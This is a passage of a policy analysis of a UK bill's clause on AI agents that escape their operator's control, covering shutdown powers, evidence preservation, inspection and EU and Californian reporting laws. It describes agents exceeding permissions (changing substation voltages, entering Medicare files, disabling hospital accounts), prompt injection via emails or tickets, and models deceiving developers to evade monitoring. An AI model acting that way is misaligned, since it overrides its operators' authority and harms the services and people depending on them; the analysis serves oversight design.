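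This is a good argument against relying on a British power to shut down AI systems for protection from superintelligent AI. It is weaker against using the power for the clause's main purpose, which is to stop an AI system that is already damaging British services. That system can do damage because it has a connection, passwords and a task. Another copy of the model in Virginia may have none of these, in which case shutting down the British copy ends the incident.

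Governments can also control access to models when the developer is under their jurisdiction. According to UK Parliament's transcript of the June debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah said the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The US government could do this because Anthropic is an American company. Britain has much less power over American developers, but it can control what runs in British buildings and what British organisations connect to.

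The best argument for a specific power is that it would require preparation. A minister with a list of contacts, a tested communication channel and an operator that has practised isolating one customer's servers can act within minutes. Without these, officials would spend the first hours of an emergency finding out who owns the data centre. But Parliament could require preparation without new clause 12 by adding a duty to prepare for Part 4 directions.

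A minister may also well be unable to establish in time that the trigger has been met. The faster model in the AI Security Institute's test typically took over the simulated network in about 15 hours, while an operator has 24 hours to send its first notice of an incident. An attack could therefore be over before the government received the notice. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard, and the National Cyber Security Centre may hear sooner through other channels, but someone still has to notice that an AI system is involved. It would be safer to base the trigger on the harm and on whether a shutdown would stop it, and to determine AI's role afterwards.

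Closing a data centre could cause the kind of disruption the closure is meant to prevent, because its other customers may include hospitals, banks and emergency services that have nothing to do with the AI system. In the June debate, Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity".

A shutdown switch would also be a target for attackers. In the same debate, several MPs worried about hidden kill switches in imported equipment, and one cited hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that someone might have been able to disable remotely. A shutdown mechanism in every British data centre would create a similar risk if an attacker could imitate the minister's orders. Operators could reduce this risk by having staff confirm each order through a second channel and turn off the equipment by hand, which would be slower but much harder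 to hack.

A minister might also misuse the power, for example by closing an unpopular chatbot after a minor incident. The need for reasonable grounds and the seven-day report would discourage this. However, the report comes after the shutdown, and the broad wording on AI's contribution would make it easy for the minister to argue that the shutdown was justified. A shutdown order that expired after 48 hours unless a judge extended it would limit the damage without slowing the first response.

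### Why users need a fallback

As PauseAI UK pointed out, an operator with no fallback has a reason to keep a compromised AI system running. Ministers would likewise hesitate to shut down a model if they thought a dozen hospitals would stop admitting patients, so a shutdown power is only credible if the people who depend on the system can manage without it. New clause 12 placed its duties on data centres, and the Lords version added AI providers, but neither required anything of the hospitals and energy companies that use the AI.

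PauseAI UK's proposed fallback requirement would have dealt with this, but how well depends on what counts as a fallback. A second model from the same developer is a poor fallback if both have the same flaw, and a model from another developer may not help if both run in the same building. Older software or manual control is slower but more independent. Manual control also requires staff who remember how to do the work, which becomes less likely the longer the AI does it.

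The law could require each operator to be able to maintain a minimum level of service, for a period set by its regulator, if a minister orders it to disconnect any one system. For example, a hospital might have to keep its emergency department open for 72 hours, and an energy company might have to show that engineers can operate its main substations by hand.

Fallbacks cost money even when nobody uses them. Regulators should therefore set a higher minimum for services that lives depend on than for those where customers would only have to wait.

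### One building and two copies of a model

Suppose a data centre in west London stores the patient records of 12 hospital trusts. An AI developer rents a third of the building to run an agent that two energy companies use to manage their networks. The developer keeps a second copy of the model in Ireland, which takes over automatically if the London servers fail. Early one Saturday the agent starts switching off substations at both companies, and 200,000 homes lose power.

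If officials realise that the agent is responsible, the trigger in new clause 12 is probably met, because the agent has compromised the companies' systems and the disruption to an essential service is already large. The minister could consider four orders, though not every version of the law would allow all four.

| Order | Hospital records | London copy | Irish copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the data centre | Unavailable, unless the trusts have a backup elsewhere | Stops | Takes over and continues |
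| Cut power to the developer's servers | Available | Stops | Takes over and continues |
| Developer withdraws the agent everywhere | Available | Stops | Stops, if the developer obeys |
| Energy companies disconnect the agent | Available | Runs, but can't reach the substations | Can't reach the substations |

Closing the data centre would be the worst choice, because twelve hospital trusts could lose their records while the Irish copy of the AI system continued the same task with the same passwords. Cutting power only to the developer's servers would spare the hospitals but wouldn't restore control of the substations. Automatic failover, which normally makes a service more reliable, would defeat both orders by switching to the Irish copy.

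An order to the developer could stop both copies. The Lords version is better suited to this than Sobel's, because it covers AI systems deployed on a substantial scale wherever they run and places duties on the companies that provide them. But if the developer has no staff or assets in the UK, the minister would depend on its cooperation, and at 4 am on a Saturday may have to rely on whichever employee can be reached.

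The energy companies should disconnect the agent first. They can cancel its passwords and block its connections without knowing where the model runs. They would probably do this without an order, provided their engineers could run the substations by hand. If they hesitated, ministers could compel them with a Part 4 direction, as long as they had already specified the companies in regulations or could use the urgent procedure.

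Disconnection would not be enough if the agent had created hidden accounts or started attacking organisations other than its customers. The minister would then have good reason to order the developer to stop both copies, and to have the London servers switched off if the developer refused or could not be reached. Closing the whole building would make sense only if the operator could not isolate those servers, or if the agent had also got into the building's control systems.

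If the minister did close the building, the hospitals could also have to wait weeks for it to reopen. Under new clause 12, the data centre would have to stay closed until the operator had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another, which might depend on the developer finding out why its agent had failed. The regulations should let the rest of the building reopen as soon as the operator has isolated the developer's servers.

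## The clause on AI agents that escape their operator's control

The clause concerns AI agents over which someone has lost oversight or control. Ministers tabled it on 19 October 2026 so that the government could learn how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper. Just over five weeks earlier, they had rejected an AI "kill switch". The Lords agreed to the clause at report stage on 26 October. It relies on regulations that ministers have not yet made, so it doesn't yet require any organisation to do anything.

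### How ministers changed their position

In February Kanishka Narayan argued against singling out AI in the incident reporting rules, and Baroness Lloyd was still resisting AI amendments at the start of September. On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier AI agents, which run on the most capable models, were increasingly able to act on their own.

His statement of 12 October went further, but promised only to consider changes to the Bill. Narayan said ministers would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The amendment followed seven days later. Ministers can hardly have consulted many operators in that week, so most of the consultation will have to happen after Parliament settles the wording of the clause.

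Ministers gave several reasons for acting. Narayan told MPs that organisations were using agents more widely and with less human oversight, which made serious incidents more likely. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In a threat update quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5 had also warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

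In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison suits a clause that provides for inspectors, but it also points to a likely weakness. Narayan called the original inspectorate insufficient for the scale of the problem, and few people can investigate an AI agent.

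By October ministers could also point to real incidents. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent researching health statistics in June got into files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Narayan thought a major cyber-attack like that one was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK.

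In the Australian incident, the agent was doing research and nobody had told it to break in. Calling this an attack obscures an important difference from a criminal break-in. A hospital can prepare for criminals by studying what they want, but it has much less information to help it prepare for an agent that was given a harmless task. This is a good reason to investigate such cases separately.

Ministers handled AI-enabled attacks by people differently. Most of their October measures against these attacks were improvements to defence, including wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems. The government's central monitoring service helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Narayan (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*), and a new legal definition of AI would not have sped up those repairs.

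### What the clause contains

| Part of the clause | What it provides | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compromise that "is or may be attributable to" loss of oversight or control | The meaning of "AI agent" and of "loss of oversight or control" |
| Regulated persons | A group on whom regulations can place duties | Which of them have which duties |
| Inspectors | Entry and search, tests, and interviews | How inspectors use these powers on systems held elsewhere |
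| Penalties | Sanctions for failing to comply | How they fit with fines for breaching the general security duty |

The first condition for triggering the clause is a compromise. Elsewhere, the Bill lets ministers make regulations about "security or operational compromises". If the word is as broad here, it covers an agent that stops a service from working as well as one that lets data out. An agent that behaves strangely inside a sealed test environment has probably not compromised anything.

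The words "is or may be" set a low threshold for linking the compromise to the agent, which makes sense at the start of an investigation. If a pump's setting changes overnight, the company may not know for days whether an agent, an employee or an intruder changed it. Without "may be", the company could turn an inspector away until someone proved that the agent was responsible, and the proof might be in the logs the inspector had come to see.

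The drawback is that if a company has agents throughout its network, almost any unexplained fault could count as one that "may be" attributable to an agent. Regulations could address this by requiring an inspector to have reasonable grounds for suspecting an agent, such as a record that it was connected to the pump at the time.

"Oversight" and "control" are alternatives, and an operator can lose one without the other. If nobody has read an agent's logs for a month, the operator has lost oversight, but the agent might still stop when told to. Another operator might have oversight but no control, for example if it can watch an agent delete files but can't stop it because the agent has changed the passwords.

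The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the clause's words, because an agent that nobody watches has no oversight to evade. If the regulations adopted the narrower meaning, they would cover a careful company whose agent got round its monitoring, but not a company that had neglected its agents. An inspector would also have to show that the agent had evaded oversight before using powers that might be needed to find that out. The regulations should therefore cover both companies.

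People also use "loss of control" for a much larger risk. On 30 November the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which he said created a new risk of loss of control. In the same exchange, Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which raised the possibility that AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The October clause would do little about that in itself, because a developer could lose track of how its models were improving without any compromise.

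The meaning of "regulated person" is unclear here, as it is for national security directions. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* suggest that it means only people whom ministers have specified in regulations under clause 29. If so, a hospital trust would have no duties about agents until ministers specified trusts.

Regulators can already inspect organisations and demand documents under the 2018 Regulations. The clause's powers are more useful when the evidence lies in how an agent behaves. To find out why an agent changed a setting, an inspector can interview the employee who gave the instruction, search for the records, and then test the agent by giving it the same instruction again.

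One test would show very little, because a language model can respond differently each time. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 50, an inspector who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The inspector would need roughly 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The inspector would also need the same version of the model, with the same permissions and the same stored notes from earlier tasks. An inspector could ask the agent to explain its behaviour, but would have to check the explanation too.

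### The four measures ministers plan

The government published its factsheet on the clause, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, before the Bill left the Lords and updated it on 3 November. The factsheet lists four measures: security requirements, notification of affected organisations, preservation of evidence, and expert review of incidents. These are plans for using the clause, so an operator that ignored all four today would not breach the clause but might well breach the general security duty.

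**Security requirements** could turn some current advice on agents into binding rules. Regulations might require an operator to give each agent its own account, limit what that account can change, and keep an off switch that the agent can't alter. An operator should arguably do all this already, because its measures must be appropriate and proportionate, but with a specific rule the regulator wouldn't have to argue this with each operator.

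Ministers should be careful about letting ordinary security certificates satisfy the new requirements, because a company can control its passwords very well and still run an agent that misreads instructions. In Grand Committee, Lord Clement-Jones proposed that anyone who met a designated standard should be presumed to have met the matching legal duty. The designated standards would have had to include ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus. His text sensibly limited the presumption to what the standard covers and let a regulator rebut it. If ministers want a standard for this purpose, ETSI's standard on securing AI is more relevant.

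**Notifying affected organisations** could fill a gap. Clause 16 already requires digital and managed service providers and data centres to notify customers who have probably been harmed by an incident, but an escaped agent can also harm people who aren't customers of the company running it. If an energy company's agent broke into a bank, clause 16 would not require the company to tell the bank. Mishcon de Reya points out that the legal requirements likely to apply to high-impact agents focus mainly on risks to users and outsiders, whereas corporate security teams are used to protecting their own organisation. A company that follows its usual incident plan may therefore fail to notify the bank.

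A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts on discovery achieves little if nobody notices the incident for months. In Muncaster's article, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that the Australian incident took months to detect and disclose. She argues that mandatory reporting has to come with monitoring of what agents do while they are running. She is right, although her company would benefit from selling that monitoring.

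**Preserving evidence** sounds like the least controversial measure, but it conflicts with the need to recover quickly. An engineer who finds an agent misbehaving will want to delete it, restore the system from a backup and get the service running. That can destroy the agent's stored notes and the record of what it was trying to do. Regulations could let the operator disconnect the agent immediately but require it to copy certain things before deleting anything, unless the delay would put people in danger:

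- the instructions the agent received, including any documents it read;
- the exact version of the model and of the software around it;
- its permissions at the time;
- every command it issued, and the result;
- any notes or memory it kept between tasks.

Many of these records may be on a supplier's servers, so the operator would need a contract that lets it demand a copy. In a hospital, the records would also contain patients' details, so the rules would have to limit how long the trust keeps them and who can read them.

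**Expert review** is the measure most likely to help other organisations. It should probably follow the model of air accident investigation, where investigators look for causes and leave others to assign blame. Engineers would speak more freely to reviewers who could not fine their employer. A regulator would still need the power to investigate negligence separately, using evidence it gathered itself.

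The Bill's proposed vendor directions would let ministers order an organisation to appoint a "skilled person". The Secretary of State would have to approve the person, who might come from a list published by the intelligence agency GCHQ. Regulations on agents could use a similar arrangement to send an independent specialist to a small operator that has no specialist of its own.

These measures need different kinds of approval:

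| Measure | What the law already requires | What ministers need to do to make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Appropriate and proportionate security | Consult, then get both Houses to approve regulations |
| Notification | Some providers must tell harmed customers | The same |
| Evidence | No specific duty to preserve an agent's records | The same |
| Expert review | Regulators can investigate | The same, if people must cooperate; nothing for a voluntary review |

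The table is based on the assumption that ministers will use the procedure they described for other changes to regulated organisations' duties. Telecompaper confirms only that regulations and consultation with industry will follow. If ministers put the security requirements in a code of practice instead, the procedure for codes would apply and the requirements would not be strictly binding.

Some of the October plans need no legislation. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working out how government should respond when an agent causes serious harm. Narayan described this as taking "the first steps". If a hospital asked for help next week, the team could advise it, but the plans alone would not give the team a right to enter a company that refused it entry.

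### An agent that changes the voltage

Suppose an electricity company asks an AI agent to find out why the voltage in one district is too high and to recommend a solution. The agent should only be able to read the settings, but a contractor has left it with permission to change them. At 10 pm on Thursday, it lowers the target voltage at nine substations and marks the task complete.

Nobody notices until Monday evening, when demand rises, the voltage at the far ends of the lines drops too low, and heat pumps in 2,000 homes switch off. An engineer finds the new settings at 9 pm, 95 hours after the agent made them. She changes them back, and the agent does nothing to stop her.

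The agent has altered the settings without authority and disrupted some customers' supply, so there has almost certainly been a compromise. On Monday night the engineer may suspect an intruder, but the agent was connected to all nine substations when the settings changed, so the compromise may be attributable to the agent.

It is harder to say whether the company lost oversight or control. The company would say that it always had control, because the agent obeyed and anyone could have cancelled its access. It might add that it had oversight too, because the agent logged each change. An inspector would reply that the log only made oversight possible, and nobody read it for four days. The inspector has the better argument, but the company might win if the regulations define oversight as the *ability* to monitor an agent.

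If the definition is based on instructions, the outcome could also depend on the employee's exact words. The employee asked for a recommendation, so the agent clearly went beyond its instructions. If the employee had typed "sort out the high voltage", the agent would arguably have done what it was told, but badly, and the homes would still have lost their heating. The regulations should therefore also take into account whether the company had authorised this kind of change.

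Suppose the engineer had spotted the settings on Friday morning, before demand rose. The company would probably have had nothing to report under clause 15, because the incident had no significant impact. The new clause could still apply, since the unauthorised change damaged the integrity of the settings whether or not anyone lost heat. The new clause would therefore let ministers require near-miss reports from operators other than data centres. It would also cover an agent that changed one trivial setting for ten seconds, unless the regulations excluded minor cases.

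Under regulations based on the four measures, a rule on permissions might have prevented the incident, as long as the company had checked what the contractor left behind. A rule on evidence would have stopped the engineer from deleting the agent on Monday night, and reviewers could then have repeated the task a few hundred times. If the agent had changed the settings in one run out of 20, other electricity companies would have wanted to know before they gave the same agent the same job.

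A duty to notify only "affected" organisations would cover a care home on one of the lines and any business that had to close, but not the 2,000 households, because they are not organisations. It could also leave out the other electricity companies that use the agent, which were not affected by this incident but could have the same problem. The regulations should therefore either define "affected" to include organisations at risk or make the regulator responsible for warning them.

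The model might run on an American developer's servers in Virginia. An inspector could enter the electricity company's control room, read the logs and interview the employee, but could not search the building where the servers are kept. The company could ask the developer to keep the old version of the model available for testing. If the developer had already replaced it, the reviewers might never find out why the agent had changed the settings.

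### What the regulations must settle

The electricity company can't work out its duties from the clause alone. Ministers would first have to answer these questions:

- What is an AI agent, and does it stop being one if a person approves each action?
- Does loss of oversight include a failure to look, and does loss of control include an agent that exceeds its instructions but stops when told?
- Does the clause cover a compromise caused by somebody else's agent?
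- If an attacker takes over an agent, is that a loss of control or an ordinary intrusion?
- Which regulated persons have duties, and do these include critical suppliers?
- How serious must a compromise be?
- Who must hear about it, and how soon?
- What evidence must an operator keep, for how long, and how does it get evidence that a supplier holds?
- Who carries out inspections and reviews, and can a regulator use what the reviewers learn to impose a fine?
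- When does each duty start?

Drafters need to decide early whether the clause covers agents that an attacker has taken over. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in an email, and the company's agent follows it and changes the voltage. The company has lost control of the agent to the criminal. If the clause excludes such cases, an inspector would have to rule out a hidden instruction before using the powers, which could take weeks. Including them would be simpler, since the company needs to preserve the same evidence whether or not an attacker was involved.

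Baker had raised similar questions before the clause appeared, saying that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. Ministers avoided having to define "frontier" by basing the clause on agents instead. An old, cheap model with an administrator's password can cause more disruption in a substation than a more advanced model that only answers questions.

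### Too late for proper scrutiny?

Smith complained on 24 October that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. She expected the following Monday's debate to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter, but they considered them as a set, late in the process, and no committee went through the new clause word by word.

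A peer made the same complaint about the Crime and Policing Bill. In the debate published by Westminster Brief, the peer said that MPs get "an hour, or two hours at most" to deal with large additions the government makes at Lords report stage. A colleague replied that the Commons had already debated that subject extensively.

Ministers can make a similar argument here, but it is less convincing. MPs had discussed AI and incident reports in February and emergency shutdowns in June. They had not discussed inspectors' powers to search premises and test an AI agent, which deserve close attention. A committee might have asked whether an inspector needs a warrant, or whether an employee must answer questions that could incriminate them.

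The better reply is that Parliament seldom legislates on cyber security, so if ministers had held the clause back for the next suitable bill, inspectors might have had no specific powers over agents until the 2030s. That justifies acting in October, but it doesn't explain why the government resisted the subject in February and early September, when a committee still had time to improve the text.

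### Does it reach foreign developers?

Smith also objects to the clause's reach over AI companies abroad. In her example, an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, and the developer falls under the Bill as a critical supplier. She thinks this could happen even when the customer builds on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The Register reported, more accurately, that model makers are not automatically covered. Under clause 12, a regulator has to designate each critical supplier individually, so a model maker is not covered just because an energy company buys its model.

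Both accounts can be true, because Smith wrote that developers "could" fall within the Bill's scope, and the power to designate suppliers extends to companies abroad. Her example of the open-weight model is weaker, because the developer must supply the regulated customer directly, and publishing a model for anyone to download probably doesn't count as direct supply. Smith's concern would be much more realistic if ministers later adopted the September proposal to include suppliers who work through intermediaries.

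Even for a designated developer, entry and search powers are of little use in California unless the developer agrees or the American authorities help.

The Australian incident suggests the opposite criticism, that the clause may be too narrow. Suppose an OpenAI agent got into an NHS trust's files during a research task. The trust would have suffered a compromise attributable to loss of control over an agent, but it would know almost nothing about that agent. OpenAI would have the logs and the model. Unless OpenAI was a regulated person for some other reason, an inspector might be able to search only the trust. Developers had already admitted to escapes by September, so this is more than a remote possibility.

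A drafter could fix this without regulating every developer. The clause could let an inspector require information from anyone who operates an agent that has compromised a regulated person's systems. This power would apply to a foreign developer only after its agent had compromised a British service, and it would not affect the release of models that had caused no such incident.

### How much is left to ministers?

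The most persuasive criticism is that Parliament agreed to powers of search and punishment before anyone had defined when inspectors can use them. Depending on how broadly a minister defines "AI agent", the inspection regime could be large or very small, with no change to the Act's wording.

The Constitution Committee reported on the Bill on 1 July, and the Lords committee that examines delegated powers reported on 21 July, according to UK Parliament's list of publications. Both reports predate the AI clause. The government's additional memorandum justifying new powers, dated 25 August, was also too early to cover it.

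The committee's July recommendations are still relevant. It objected to a power that would let ministers change how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice, and to another, in clause 40, that would let them use regulations to change what their own reports on the law must cover. Both powers would let ministers loosen requirements that Parliament had placed on them. Clement-Jones tabled amendments to remove both.

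The AI clause raises a different problem, which is mainly uncertainty about companies' duties. A minister would not escape scrutiny by defining "agent". The usual case for flexibility applies much better to technical details, such as which logs to keep, than to the basic question of what losing control means. Parliament could have answered that question in the clause.

Ministers can point to the vote on the regulations in both Houses as a safeguard. It is a limited one, because MPs and peers can't amend regulations and very rarely reject them. If the regulations contained a good rule on evidence and a bad definition of oversight, Parliament would have to accept or reject both.

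Consultation is therefore the main chance to improve the details. In Grand Committee, Clement-Jones proposed that consultations last at least eight weeks, be open to anyone interested, and include questions about cost and practical effects. The government would have had to publish its response before the rules took effect, and could have shortened the period only if the matter was urgent and it explained why. This minimum standard would suit the AI clause well, because the people who know how agents fail include small software companies and hospital engineers whom officials might not think to invite.

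Publishing the draft regulations with the consultation would help more than asking general questions about AI risk. An electricity company could then test the proposed definitions against its own agents and tell ministers where the definitions gave absurd results.

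## How EU and US laws divide the same task

The UK government chose to deal with AI agents in a law that mostly regulates the organisations using them. The EU divides the same task among three laws, one each for operators, products and AI models. The US has no federal equivalent, but California requires AI developers to report some incidents.

### Which EU law covers what

| Law | Who has duties | When the duties start |
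|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Operators of important services, including hospitals | Member states had to apply it from October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected hardware | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties in December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that make the systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
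| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | The models' developers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

**NIS2** is the closest of these to the UK Bill. It requires medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to manage the risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers. Its duties don't mention AI, so a hospital has to secure an AI agent as it would any other software. NIS2 is a directive, and each member state writes the rules into its own law, with details that vary.

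NIS2's reporting rules differ from the Bill's in two ways that matter for AI. Under NIS2, an incident is reportable if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption, even if it hasn't caused any. An electricity company whose AI agent silenced the alarms at 40 substations without cutting anyone's power would probably have to report it in France but not in Britain. Within a month of its 72-hour notification, the operator must also send a final report that gives the likely root cause. A hospital whose AI agent caused an incident could hardly leave the agent out of that report. These two rules would achieve much of what Iqbal Mohamed's February amendments were meant to achieve, without a definition of AI.

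**The Cyber Resilience Act** places duties on the company that makes a product. Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability. Before these rules, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

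Whether the Act covers an AI agent depends on how the developer sells it. An agent that a hospital installs on its own computers is a product. The model on the developer's servers counts as part of that product if the same company designed it and the agent can't work without it. If the hospital's staff only use the model through a website, it is generally a service outside the Act. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it normally wouldn't cover a model that marks tumours on scans.

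**The AI Act** has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the largest models. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency patients by urgency and safety components in the supply of water or electricity. Their makers must protect them against attacks, including data poisoning, which the Act names, whereas the UK's general duty leaves operators to work out which attacks to protect against. Makers will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

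None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The duty to report serious incidents also depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it should start on the same dates.

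The amendments did not delay the rules for the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test such a model, including by simulating attacks, and protect it and its servers from theft and tampering. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power the UK's AI Security Institute lacks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

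### Incident reports from developers in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It has extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, such as publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. All of them must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

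- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

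The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

These thresholds are high. When an OpenAI agent got into files on the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, nobody was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report under SB 53 unless the agent had also deceived the company. Only the last of the four kinds of incident can cover a near miss. The UK's October clause has a much lower threshold because it doesn't require injury.

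*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The UK Bill allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for a serious security failure.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order was expected to affect California most, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It directs federal lawyers to challenge such laws, but a president can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. An override by Congress is a real possibility. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members published a proposal that would stop states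 from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

Meanwhile, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on the most advanced models by October 2026, and both laws include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

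### One hospital incident under five regimes

Suppose a large American developer sells an AI agent that hospitals install on their computers and that relies on a model on the developer's servers. On Monday at 8 am, a hospital's IT department asks the agent to remove unused accounts. The agent misjudges which accounts are unused and disables 3,000, including those that laboratory equipment uses to send results. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere for six hours and recovers by the evening. No patient suffers serious harm, and no attacker is involved.

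In the table, the hospital is in the UK for the first column, in an EU country for the next three, and in California for the last.

| | UK Bill | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act (largest models) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Hospital | Hospital | Developer, as manufacturer | Developer | Developer |
| To whom | Health regulator and NCSC | National incident response team or regulator | National incident response team and ENISA | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services |
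| How soon | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | The same, for a severe incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Is this incident reportable? | Probably, depending on the threshold | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| Must anyone examine the model? | No | No, but the hospital must report the likely cause | Not yet; the maker must test its product from December 2027 | The developer must test it, and the Commission may | The developer assesses catastrophic risks; no outsider has to |

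The developer may therefore report nothing under the three laws that place duties on it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, which did not happen here. That leaves the duty to report a "severe incident", which is one that damages the product's ability to protect data or functions, or that lets malicious code in. The developer could argue that the agent made a bad decision and the product's own security was never affected.

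The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious and *irreversible* disruption of critical infrastructure, but this hospital was working normally by the evening. The agent would not be a high-risk system, even after December 2027, because managing staff accounts is not one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. SB 53 would not apply because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer.

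The UK's October clause could be the most useful law for this incident. If ministers make the regulations, an inspector could test the agent with the developer's cooperation, no matter how quickly the hospital had recovered.

The reporting duties would change if someone had hidden an instruction in a support ticket to make the agent disable the accounts, and a patient had died because a blood result never arrived. The developer would probably have to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. The death would make the event a serious incident under the AI Act, and probably a loss of control that caused a death under SB 53. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the developer would have ten days to report the death to the AI Office.

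### Duplicate reports and gaps

In that second version, a hospital in the EU would send three documents under NIS2 and probably a fourth to the data protection authority, because patients' records had become unavailable. The developer would send three under the Cyber Resilience Act, at least one to the AI Office and perhaps one to California. Together, that makes nine documents under five laws about the same disabled accounts. In the UK, the hospital would send two under the Bill and probably one to the data protection regulator.

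There is plenty of evidence that duplication exists, but little on how much of a burden it is. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. That figure overstates the burden on any one organisation, since a hospital doesn't have to follow the rules for pipelines. UK Finance's complaint about overlapping reports is more relevant to that burden, but it doesn't include a measure of the time the reports take.

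The EU has also recognised the problem, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under five laws, including NIS2 and data protection law but not the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already has a smaller version. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes an online tool that lets manufacturers notify both the national team and ENISA with a single submission.

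A drawback of a shared platform is that it collects details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The European Commission's *CRA reporting* page explains that, in exceptional cases, a national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts for cyber-security reasons. A British regulator that collected reports on AI agents would need a similar rule, particularly if it planned to share those reports with the AI Security Institute and several sector regulators.

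Two reports on the same incident can be useful if someone reads them together, because the hospital and the developer know different things. The hospital knows how long the laboratory lost its connection, and the developer can see whether the agent has disabled accounts at 30 other hospitals that week. Under the EU's arrangement, however, the reports go to different authorities, and the hospital's regulator may not see the developer's.

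The gaps between the laws are harder to justify. If a hospital installs an agent, the agent's manufacturer has reporting duties, but if it uses the same model through a website, there may be no manufacturer with those duties, even though the model can fail in the same way. Developers also have some influence over which law applies, because they choose how to sell the model. And lawyers have to settle these classifications before anyone knows who should report, which is difficult with a 24-hour deadline.

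The UK's approach avoids most of this. A hospital has one cyber-security regulator and one form to complete, and doesn't need to decide whether the agent is a product, a service or a high-risk system. However, the regulator learns about the agent only from the hospital, because the developer usually has no duty to report. The UK has no product law to fill this gap, because its 2022 rules on connected devices cover consumer goods such as smart doorbells, not hospital software.

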